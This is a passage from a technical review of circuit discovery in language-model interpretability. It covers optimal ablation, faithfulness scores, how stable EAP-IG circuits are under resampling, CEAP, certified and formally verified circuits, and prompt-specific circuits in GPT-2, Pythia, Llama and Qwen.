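*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, by making one input look like another or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The 0% on Sports Players is a clear example of spoofing.

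Only deletion shows how much a component matters, so Li and Janson look for the replacement that misleads the model least. For a component A in a model M, they choose the constant a* that minimises the average loss over the task's prompts x:

a* = argminₐ E[Loss(M[A←a](x), M(x))]

Here M[A←a](x) is the model's output on x when A has the fixed value a. Because a* has no closed formula, Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. a* is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. By definition, no other constant harms the model's performance less, and Li and Janson prove that replacements drawn at random, independently of the prompt, can't do better on average either.

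"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compared the damage from different ablations of the heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as means, and 18% as much as activations from an unrelated IOI prompt. The extra damage from these alternatives must be spoofing, meaning that the replacement values gave later components misleading information. Activations from a matching corrupted prompt, the usual choice in circuit discovery, were much closer to optimal ablation, which caused 89% as much damage as they did.

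The gap is wider for whole circuits. The best 1,000-edge IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best one under resampling from corrupted prompts, and 62% lower than the best one under mean ablation.

Optimal ablation also makes the human circuits look better. Under it, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson found had a KL divergence only 29% below the human circuit's on IOI and 42% below on Greater-Than. With the other ablations, searches found smaller circuits whose KL divergence was 84–85% below the human circuit's on IOI and 70–84% below on Greater-Than. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older tests penalise good circuits for spoofing.

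That inference assumes that the human circuits contain the right components, which the tests are partly meant to establish. Shi and colleagues found redundant edges in the Greater-Than circuit, so some of the gap may come from edges that really are unnecessary. ACDC also can't use optimal ablation, because the best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit and ACDC compares thousands of candidate circuits. Li and Janson developed a method that learns the circuit and the constants together.

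Circuits found with optimal ablation also depend on the ablation. Like a mean, the fitted constant can supply whatever all the task's prompts have in common, such as a boost to every name, so the search can miss the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all.

### Why single prompts get extreme scores

Wu and colleagues offer a largely reassuring explanation for scores in the thousands of percent. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal of 1. They found a separate circuit for every prompt, so no circuit had to fit several prompts, but the scores varied enormously. For one prompt about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, a circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, while a larger circuit had one of about 80.

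The worst scores generally occurred where changing the prompt had little effect on the full model's output, which made the denominator small. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts, so the scores did not reflect unusually large circuit errors. Small denominators may also have produced poor scores on IOI, where GPT-2 Small's imperfect accuracy suggests that its logit difference is sometimes close to zero.

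Wu and colleagues also found that circuits of a fixed size capture a smaller share of the effect on weak prompts. They attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. When the model reacts more strongly, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about the same.

Suppose that on a strong prompt the circuit's edges contribute 3.5 to the logit difference and all other edges contribute 0.5. The circuit then accounts for 3.5 of 4, or 87.5%. On a weak prompt the circuit's edges contribute 0.2 and the others 0.3, so the circuit accounts for 40%, even though the absolute gap between the circuit and the full model has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.3.

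Wu and colleagues checked these patterns on subject–verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Most of the patterns held, but many individual correlations were not significant. On Greater-Than, the absolute gap grew with the strength of the model's reaction up to a point and then shrank, so they left out the prompts with the strongest reactions when testing that pattern.

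They recommend the ratio of means, which Wang and colleagues used, because it gives less weight to prompts on which the model's output barely changes. It also matches the way discovery methods add up edge scores over prompts. But as the two invented prompts show, a circuit can score 100% on this measure while missing on both. A researcher can guard against this by also reporting the average absolute gap, which is 1 in that example.

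This explanation does not cover all the evidence against the published circuits. Wu and colleagues studied circuits found by their own method, not the ones found by humans. A small denominator can also distort only a ratio, and two of the tests don't use one. The equivalence test of Shi and colleagues counts whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt. The worst-case test uses KL divergence, and in its matched IOI failures the circuit chose the wrong person.

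## Running EAP-IG again on resampled data and with other settings

EAP-IG calculates its edge scores from a sample of prompts, so another sample from the same source can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026; first posted in October 2025 and since revised) measured how much the circuit changes in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that should come with a margin of error, like an opinion poll result.

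### The circuit as an estimate

Patching an edge gives its exact effect on the metric for one pair of prompts. A researcher wants the average of this effect over every prompt that could represent the task, but can only calculate it over a finite dataset. A selection rule, such as keeping the k highest-scoring edges, then determines which edges form the circuit based on these averages.

Méloux and colleagues studied IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For their main test, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by randomly sampling prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They ran the whole search on each dataset and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. In further tests, they generated new datasets, reworded the prompts, added noise or changed the search settings.

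### From varying effects to different circuits

The instability starts with the model itself. On IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's exact effect for each pair of prompts and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. Because the calculation is exact, this spread comes from edges mattering more on some prompts than on others, not from measurement error.

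EAP adds its own error. The standard deviation of its scores often exceeded their mean. EAP's scores were smaller and less spread out than the exact effects in absolute terms, so their variation was larger only relative to their size. This comparison used plain EAP, whereas the circuits in the resampling tests came from EAP-IG.

Averaging over many prompts removes much of this variation, but a strict cut-off can magnify what remains. Suppose edges A and B have true average scores of 0.050 and 0.048, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean, and the circuit has room for only one of them. With 100 independent prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.005, larger than the gap between them. B outscores A in nearly 40% of samples, and the circuit changes even though the scores have barely moved. With 10,000 prompts, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. An edge with an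 average of 0.200 would be included in either case.

Some instability should therefore disappear with more data, but some may remain because several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues say their results fit both explanations. In GPT-2 Small, the Jaccard indices sometimes formed separate clusters. A search that switched between distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but a few borderline edges could also produce it.

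### How much the circuits changed

The mean Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling was 0.561 across all models and tasks. Two 100-edge circuits with this index share about 72 edges. The index varied widely among the models and tasks. In the table, the error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
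|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

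Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Two 100-edge circuits would have to share at least 89 edges to score that high. Only GPT-2 Small's agreement circuit passed, and that circuit had a single edge in the test of different settings. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same edges would also pass, so a stability score means little without the circuit's size and faithfulness.

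The circuits were much more stable on newly generated datasets, with a mean of 0.790. Méloux and colleagues infer that the mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than to sampling noise. This is puzzling, because a bootstrap dataset is meant to imitate a fresh sample of the same size, so the two tests should give similar answers if the underlying prompts are alike. On IOI in the base Llama model, the mean error was 0.66 in the bootstrap test and 0.15 on new datasets, a gap that resampling alone is unlikely to produce. The original dataset probably differed from the generated ones in size or content, and part of the instability behind the 0.561 may come from that dataset.

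This also weakens the comparison between models. Méloux and colleagues report that circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small, and that instruction tuning made little difference overall. On IOI, GPT-2 Small scored 0.67 under bootstrap resampling, against 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models, but on new datasets the base Llama model scored almost the same as GPT-2 Small (0.86 against 0.88). On subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 Small's perfect score comes from the one-edge circuit.

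### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of EAP and its variants on the same data. The configurations differed in how they estimated each effect, how they combined scores over prompts and what they substituted for ablated signals. For each task, the researchers took one of the seven circuits as the median circuit and measured how much the others overlapped with it.

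Some of the overlaps were tiny in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On Greater-Than, a 10-edge circuit shared three edges with the 28-edge median circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The search that found the 10-edge circuit took the median score over prompts instead of the sum, and used corrupted activations instead of averages. On IOI, a variant that uses gradients only from the clean and corrupted prompts, without the steps between them, found a 9-edge circuit that shared one edge with the 6-edge median circuit, an index of 0.071. Subject–verb agreement was less sensitive, with overlaps between 0.53 and 1.00.

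For Greater-Than, most of the disagreement comes from the switch from sum to median. When the search used sums and corrupted activations, it found 16 edges, all of them in the 28-edge circuit, so changing only the ablation shrank the circuit without adding new edges. But at most three of the 10 edges can also be among those 16. The two rules favour different edges because an edge that matters greatly on a tenth of the prompts can have a large sum but a median near zero.

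Two circuits can also have a low Jaccard index just because they differ in size. In the base Llama model, one configuration returned 448 edges for IOI, and this circuit had an index of 0.016 with the 7-edge median circuit. That is 7 divided by 448, the highest index possible for circuits of these sizes, so the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one contains would separate such cases from real disagreement.

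These circuits are unusually small. EAP-IG with sums and corrupted activations returned between 1 and 26 edges, depending on the model and task. Its IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small had 20 edges, or 0.06% of the model's edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2%. In a circuit of seven edges, replacing two lowers the index to 0.56.

Many of the circuits also perform poorly. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the five configurations that used corrupted activations found circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all with an error of 0.69 and the same KL divergence to two digits. On Greater-Than, all five had an error of 0.20, again with identical KL divergences. When circuits with different edges get the same scores, the most likely explanation is that none of them has much effect and the scores mostly reflect the ablated model. The overlaps of 0.086 and 0.071 are good evidence that the settings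 change what EAP returns, but weak evidence that a search for larger, faithful circuits would be equally unstable.

Méloux and colleagues also varied many settings at once on Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, producing 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any of these circuits. About half of the 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and seven in more than 70%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The searches thus drew on the same small part of the model and shared a few edges, but most of the other edges varied from circuit to circuit. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so losing a central edge lowers it as much as losing a marginal one. It also doesn't measure whether two circuits compute different things.

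In another test, the researchers made corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the clean inputs' token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges changed with the strength, and the Jaccard index varied most, relative to its mean, at about 0.2. Méloux and colleagues point out that changing the strength changes what is being tested, because the components that respond to a small disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one. They recommend reporting results over a range of strengths.

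All these tests used EAP and its variants. Méloux and colleagues argue that other methods face the same problem because they too must combine evidence from a finite dataset and decide which edges to keep. Edge Pruning's circuits also vary with the random starting point, which is consistent with their argument.

### Better scores: CEAP

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG scores edges, which their variant CEAP (conductance-based EAP) is meant to improve. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps. Let aₖ be the value of an activation at step k, and gₖ the gradient of the metric with respect to it. The scores are

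EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) · (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1. An edge's score is the sum over all the activations it carries. The two methods take about the same amount of computing.

Their scores differ when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose A and B both go from 0 to 1 in two steps, and each adds its own contribution to the metric.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
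| Step 1: change, gradient | 0.1, 4 | 0.5, 2 |
| Step 2: change, gradient | 0.9, 1 | 0.5, 2 |
| True contribution | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| EAP-IG score | 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 | 1 × 2 = 2.0 |
| CEAP score | 1.3 | 2.0 |

EAP-IG ranks A above B because it gives full weight to a steep gradient that applied during only a tenth of A's change. Dividing the same path into more steps would not help.

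Wu and colleagues consider functions that are a sum of separate branches, as in the example. A scoring method has what they call additive order preservation if, whenever patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, the first branch gets the larger absolute score. They prove that conductance has this property and integrated gradients do not. In such a sum, the conductance of a branch equals its contribution, so conductance ranks the branches correctly.

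A transformer is not a sum of separate branches, because later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones in nonlinear ways. Wu and colleagues regard order preservation as a minimum requirement for a scoring method rather than a guarantee for real models. The theorem also concerns the ranking of edges on a given input, not how much that ranking changes with the data, so any gain in stability has to be shown by experiment.

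To measure stability, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task. They ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each subset and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between all six pairs of circuits, over a range of circuit sizes. The tests covered subject–verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. They were also about as faithful, so CEAP did not gain stability by choosing irrelevant edges.

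This supports CEAP as a replacement for EAP-IG, but the improvement varies, and six pairs give only a rough estimate of its size. Wu and colleagues also searched for circuits in each template separately, because different templates activate different circuits, so their results exclude variation that a mixed dataset would contain. Researchers using CEAP must still make the other choices, including the ablation, the circuit size and the rule for combining scores over prompts.

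### Keeping only the edges that survive deletion

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, accept that the search is unstable and try to prove which of its decisions are stable. Their procedure works with any discovery method whose result does not depend on the order of the prompts.

1. Delete each prompt in the dataset with a fixed probability p, such as 0.95.
2. Run the discovery method on whatever is left.
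3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears in the circuit.
4. Certify an edge as in the circuit if it appears with a probability above a threshold τ, such as 0.9, and as out if it is absent with a probability above τ. Leave all remaining edges undecided and exclude them from the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

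r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

If two datasets differ in r prompts, a round of deletion removes all of those prompts with probability at least pʳ, and the search then runs on the same data in both cases. An edge's probability of appearing therefore differs between the two datasets by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.99 and r = 50, pʳ is about 0.605. An edge that appears with probability above 0.9 on one dataset therefore appears with probability above 0.9 − 0.395 = 0.505 on the other, so it still appears in most rounds.

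Anani and colleagues describe this as a proof, with 99.9% confidence, that the certified circuit remains unchanged. They show the slightly weaker result that the majority vote on each certified edge remains unchanged. An edge whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.51 keeps its majority but no longer reaches the threshold, so it could drop out as undecided if the full procedure were run on the edited dataset.

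Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small, with 100 prompts per task. At their highest accuracy, certified and ordinary circuits both answered every test prompt of the original kind correctly, but the certified circuits were smaller, with 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% on IOI and 1% instead of 4% on Greater-Than. The guarantees covered 9 edits on IOI and 50 on Greater-Than. The researchers tried several values of p and τ for each task and reported the best, which may overstate the certified circuits' advantage.

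The guarantee against 50 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts comes from deleting 99% of the prompts in each round. On average one prompt survives, so the vote mostly measures which edges EAP-IG selects from single prompts. About 37% of rounds would have no prompts left. An edge could therefore appear in 90% of rounds only if the software returned a default circuit for the empty rounds or drew again, and drawing again would depart from the random deletion that the proof assumes.

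The certificate applies to a particular discovery method with particular settings, so it does not cover a change of ablation, metric or scoring rule. It also does not show that the circuit is right, since a method that made the same mistake on every subset would still be certified. The overlap tests used image classifiers, where repeating the random deletions on the same data gave a mean overlap of 0.973. That figure measures the randomness of the procedure, so it is not comparable to the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found for language models on resampled data.

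### Proofs about a fixed circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer guarantees of a different kind. They start from the observation that a circuit can match the full model on every tested input and still fail on one that is slightly different. Their method proves one or both of the following for a given circuit:

- Input robustness: the outputs of the circuit and the full model never differ by more than a set tolerance for any input within a given distance of the test inputs. Signals outside the circuit stay at fixed values.
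- Patching robustness: on the test inputs, the outputs stay within the tolerance whichever substitute signals one uses, as long as some input from a given range would produce them.

To prove input robustness, the method joins the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. A neural network verifier, a program that calculates bounds on what a network can output, then checks that the outputs of the two halves never differ by more than the tolerance. The search removes a component only if the verifier can still prove the property without it.

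The next table compares this search with one that checks only sampled inputs. Robustness is the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance over the whole range of inputs. Circuit size is counted in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Image dataset | Size, sampled search | Robustness, sampled search | Size, provable search | Time, provable search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
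| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The provable circuits are all robust by construction and only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but the sampled search takes less than a second. In a separate patching test, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within tolerance over the full range of substitute signals. Miller and colleagues tried a few ablations on published circuits, and this test extends their finding to continuous ranges.

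Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the ranges of inputs and substitute signals, adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. A greedy search then ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. The tests in language models do not meet these conditions, because adding a head that makes the right answer less likely can lower a circuit's score.

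None of this ensures that another search would find the same circuit. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network of six nodes in which one node alone reproduces the output, and so does a pair of other nodes. Removing any node from either circuit breaks it. The two circuits have no nodes in common, so their Jaccard index is 0. Both could be proved faithful, whereas the certificates of Anani and colleagues concern which components a search selects. The computation that verification requires is also an obstacle, since the experiments used small vision networks and current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

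### Stable circuits for animacy

The strongest evidence of stability comes from *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which ran ordinary EAP-IG on three different sets of 500 prompt pairs, each selected with a different random seed. The task is to continue "The victim was examined by the" with an animate noun, such as "officer", and "The victim was blinded by the" with an inanimate one. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, the circuits from different seeds had a Jaccard index between 0.8 and 1.0 and reached the same faithfulness at the same size.

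The samples were mostly different, since each model had more than 4,200 suitable pairs and two random sets of 500 would share only about 55 to 60. Chance does not explain the overlap between the circuits either. The circuits contained between 1.7% and 13% of the edges, and two random selections of 13% would have an index of about 0.07.

Several features of the study probably helped:

- The circuits were much larger, with 1,342 to 16,806 edges, and recovered at least 85% of the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues often compared circuits with fewer than 30 edges and high error.
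- All prompts followed one template and drew on a limited set of nouns and verbs, so even different pairs had much of their wording in common.
- The search used only pairs on which the model clearly preferred the right kind of noun, which leaves out the weakest and probably noisiest cases.
- The metric averaged the logits of more than 800 nouns instead of comparing two names, so the quirks of single words mattered less.
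- The researchers merged the separate edges into a head's query, key and value inputs. A search that switches from a head's key input to its value input would change the circuit in the Méloux study but not here.

Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The results of the two studies are also closer than a comparison of 0.561 with 0.8–1.0 suggests, because drawing new pairs from a large pool is more like the test on newly generated datasets, where Méloux and colleagues found a mean of 0.790, than like their bootstrap test. Three seeds are also few compared with 100 resamples.

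The animacy circuits were less stable when the task itself changed. When the researchers replaced the target nouns with names of people, places and products and searched again, the overlap with the original circuit was 0.42 in GPT-2 Small, 0.68 in Gemma, 0.36 in Qwen and 0.075 in Llama. Here too, the low Llama figure comes from a difference in circuit size. The new circuit had 1,358 edges and the original 16,806, but 94% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. With circuits of equal size, Llama's overlap was 0.45.

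*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* also provides evidence that the top-ranked edges matter more than the rest. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring edges reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06 in the four models. Ablating any of the other sets of 20 that the researchers tried, all from ranks 21 to 200, left it at 0.58 or higher. If other tasks follow this pattern, a resampled circuit could lose many low-ranked edges and still keep the few that the behaviour depends on most. The Jaccard index would give each of those losses the same weight as the loss of a top-ranked edge.

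## The same task in different words: circuits that fail on new prompts

EAP-IG averages each edge's score over a whole dataset before it selects a circuit, which assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way. Suppose the model uses one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the rest. An edge that scores 0.10 on one half and 0 on the other averages 0.05, so it still ranks above an edge that scores 0.02 on every prompt. The circuit therefore includes the strongest edges of both mechanisms, but doesn't show that they belong to separate mechanisms.

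Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption on four tasks:

- IOI
- entity binding: the model reads which object is in which box, for example that a coin is in box A and a spoon in box F, and should complete "Box A contains the" with "coin"
- arithmetic: "10 + 50 =" should lead to "60"
- sequence completion: the model continues a repeating list of names.

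They tested GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it can do reasonably well. They therefore tested arithmetic only on Llama, and entity binding only on Llama and Qwen. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues first ran EAP-IG on Llama three times with 600 prompts each, once on arithmetic alone, once on entity binding alone, and once on an equal mixture of the two. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks.

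| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. On entity binding it scores 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the circuit built for that task alone. This difference may be noise, since drawing different test prompts can shift Llama's scores on this task by about as much.

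Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had mostly combined the two single-task circuits rather than finding a new mechanism that serves both tasks. The faithfulness scores alone would not have been enough to tell these two outcomes apart.

EAP-IG gave similar results for all ten combinations of model and task pair. The most extreme case was GPT-2 Small, where the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than the fully ablated model, yet the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Plain EAP gave similar results in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for one task. Rai and colleagues therefore claim that merging can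 happen unnoticed, not that it always does. Their 5% budget may also make merging easier, since the smaller circuits that Hanna and colleagues look for might not be able to contain two mechanisms.

### Testing circuits on variants of a task

Researchers are unlikely to mix arithmetic with entity binding by accident, but even a dataset for a single task can contain prompts that the model handles in different ways. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. The variants differ in complexity (two or three people in an IOI sentence), syntax (active or passive voice, or a different order of names) or domain ("Person X and Person Y" instead of "Mary and John"). They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the test prompts of related variants.

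Let f(C, D) be the faithfulness of circuit C on test prompts D. When a circuit from variant i runs on variant j, its shortfall is

shortfall(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

The shortfall compares the imported circuit with the one found on variant j itself. To estimate noise, Rai and colleagues repeatedly drew two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts and compared the same circuit's scores on them. The noise floor is the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded, and its median was 5.6 percentage points. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

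| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions. But 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. On sequence completion, every circuit works on every variant.

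The clearest example of one-way transfer comes from entity binding in Qwen. The prompts list eight objects in eight boxes and then ask about one box. The variants differ only in that box's position in the list.

| Circuit | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found on questions about the 1st | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Found on questions about the 8th | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
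| Found on questions about that position | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

On questions about the last object, the circuit for the first object scores 0.27, while the last object's own circuit scores 0.93. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first object's circuit's score on questions about the first object, but the detailed results give 0.80.) Most of the drop occurs between the seventh and eighth positions, so distance along the list doesn't fully explain it. The last object comes just before the question, and the model may have a separate way of retrieving it. The circuit for the last object scores 1.22 on questions about the first, which counts as a successful transfer.

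That score shows a weakness in the criterion, which penalises a circuit for falling short but not for overshooting. In Qwen, a circuit found on lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the circuit found on lists of two scores 1.11. This also counts as a success, although a circuit that scores 1.98 describes the model badly. The circuit found on lists of two fails on lists of eight, so a criterion that penalised overshooting would move this pair from "one way" to "neither way".

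Other features of the test make failures look more serious than they are. The noise floor reflects the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, even though two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant have a Jaccard index of only 0.58. The test also counts some very small shortfalls as failures. On arithmetic, no imported circuit falls more than about three points short, but two pairs still fail in one direction because the noise floors are so low.

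The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for distinct mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, compare IOI sentences that use names with IOI sentences that use "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 Small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on the letter prompts, where the letter circuit scores 0.83. The letter circuit scores 0.60 on the name prompts, where the name circuit scores 0.73. A chance result is unlikely to recur in all three models. Some of the other pairs are weaker evidence. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth position falls short by 5.9 points when tested on the fourth, just above the noise floor of 5.3.

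Overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether they transfer. The median Jaccard index is 0.45 for pairs that transfer in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transfer in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both. Makou and colleagues likewise warn that different edges are not enough to show that two circuits use different mechanisms.

Differences in behaviour can provide independent evidence that a model uses different procedures for similar problems. Sun found that addition problems fell into about five groups by number of digits, with problems whose first number was longer in a different group from those whose second number was longer. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy could differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on which number came first. A model that applied the same procedure to both should do about equally well.

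### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups and then finding a separate circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version uses the edge scores themselves to form the groups:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
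3. Compress these patterns of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to put prompts with similar patterns in the same group.
5. Run EAP-IG on each group as usual.

The method uses no task or variant labels. In all three models, when it was given a mixture of tasks, every group it formed contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits from IOI groups were highly faithful on IOI prompts and scored near zero on almost all sequence-completion prompts, and the reverse held for circuits from the other groups. Random groups of the same sizes produced circuits that worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixture experiment.

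Within a task, the grouping worked best on the seven pairs that fail both ways. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant. The resulting circuits divided the two variants between them clearly for four of these pairs and more weakly for a fifth. Random groups produced a division for two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping.

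The results within a task also depend on knowing the number of variants, which a user would not know on a new task. Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to match the two or three variants because the automatic rule for choosing it produced far too many, with a median of ten.

Separate groups also do not prove separate mechanisms. In Llama, the grouping put 199 of 200 prompts from the simplest sequence-completion variant into a group of their own, although the circuit for each variant of that task also works on the others. However, the method does not react to every surface change, since it did not separate entity-binding prompts with commas from those with full stops. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses and test them using faithfulness. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which is necessary for choosing the right circuit to explain it.

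### Templates and nearly disjoint circuits

Wu and colleagues looked for the same problem by finding a circuit for each prompt. They took 1,000 prompts from different templates, scored the edges with CEAP, and chose the circuit size at which average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2. They then calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the prompt templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

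The agreement templates differ in both their wording and where the verb's subject appears. In "The books that the author", the next verb must agree with the last word, so the model can get the subject's number from the current position. In "The author next to the books", the model has to retrieve "author" from earlier in the sentence. If the two groups follow this distinction, the small overlap between their circuits is unsurprising.

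Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. Their data do not show that the number of circuits keeps growing with the number of templates. The agreement dataset has 30 templates, counting singular and plural versions separately, but only two clearly separated groups emerged. A few circuits might cover most ordinary phrasings, although a new template might not fit any of them.

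This uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to use a circuit to control a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on one prompt and tried to use it to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained to have few non-zero weights would reuse one circuit across templates. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks. The increase may therefore come from components that serve many purposes, and they found no strong evidence that sparse training solves the problem.

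### Name order and the signals between heads

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also finds a circuit for each prompt, but without patching. Its method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head, it works out which earlier components caused the head to attend to a particular word, and which direction in the residual stream carried the information. It then repeats this for the heads further upstream. Each edge here is a specific signal, so two circuits can connect the same heads through different signals.

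Running ACC++ on IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders produced two clusters of circuits in GPT-2 Small, one for the ABBA order, in which the answer comes before the repeated name, and one for BABA. Wording made no clear difference within either cluster. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that were grouped by wording. Whether a change to the prompt is superficial therefore depends on the model, and a robustness test that varied only the wording would have missed the split in GPT-2 Small.

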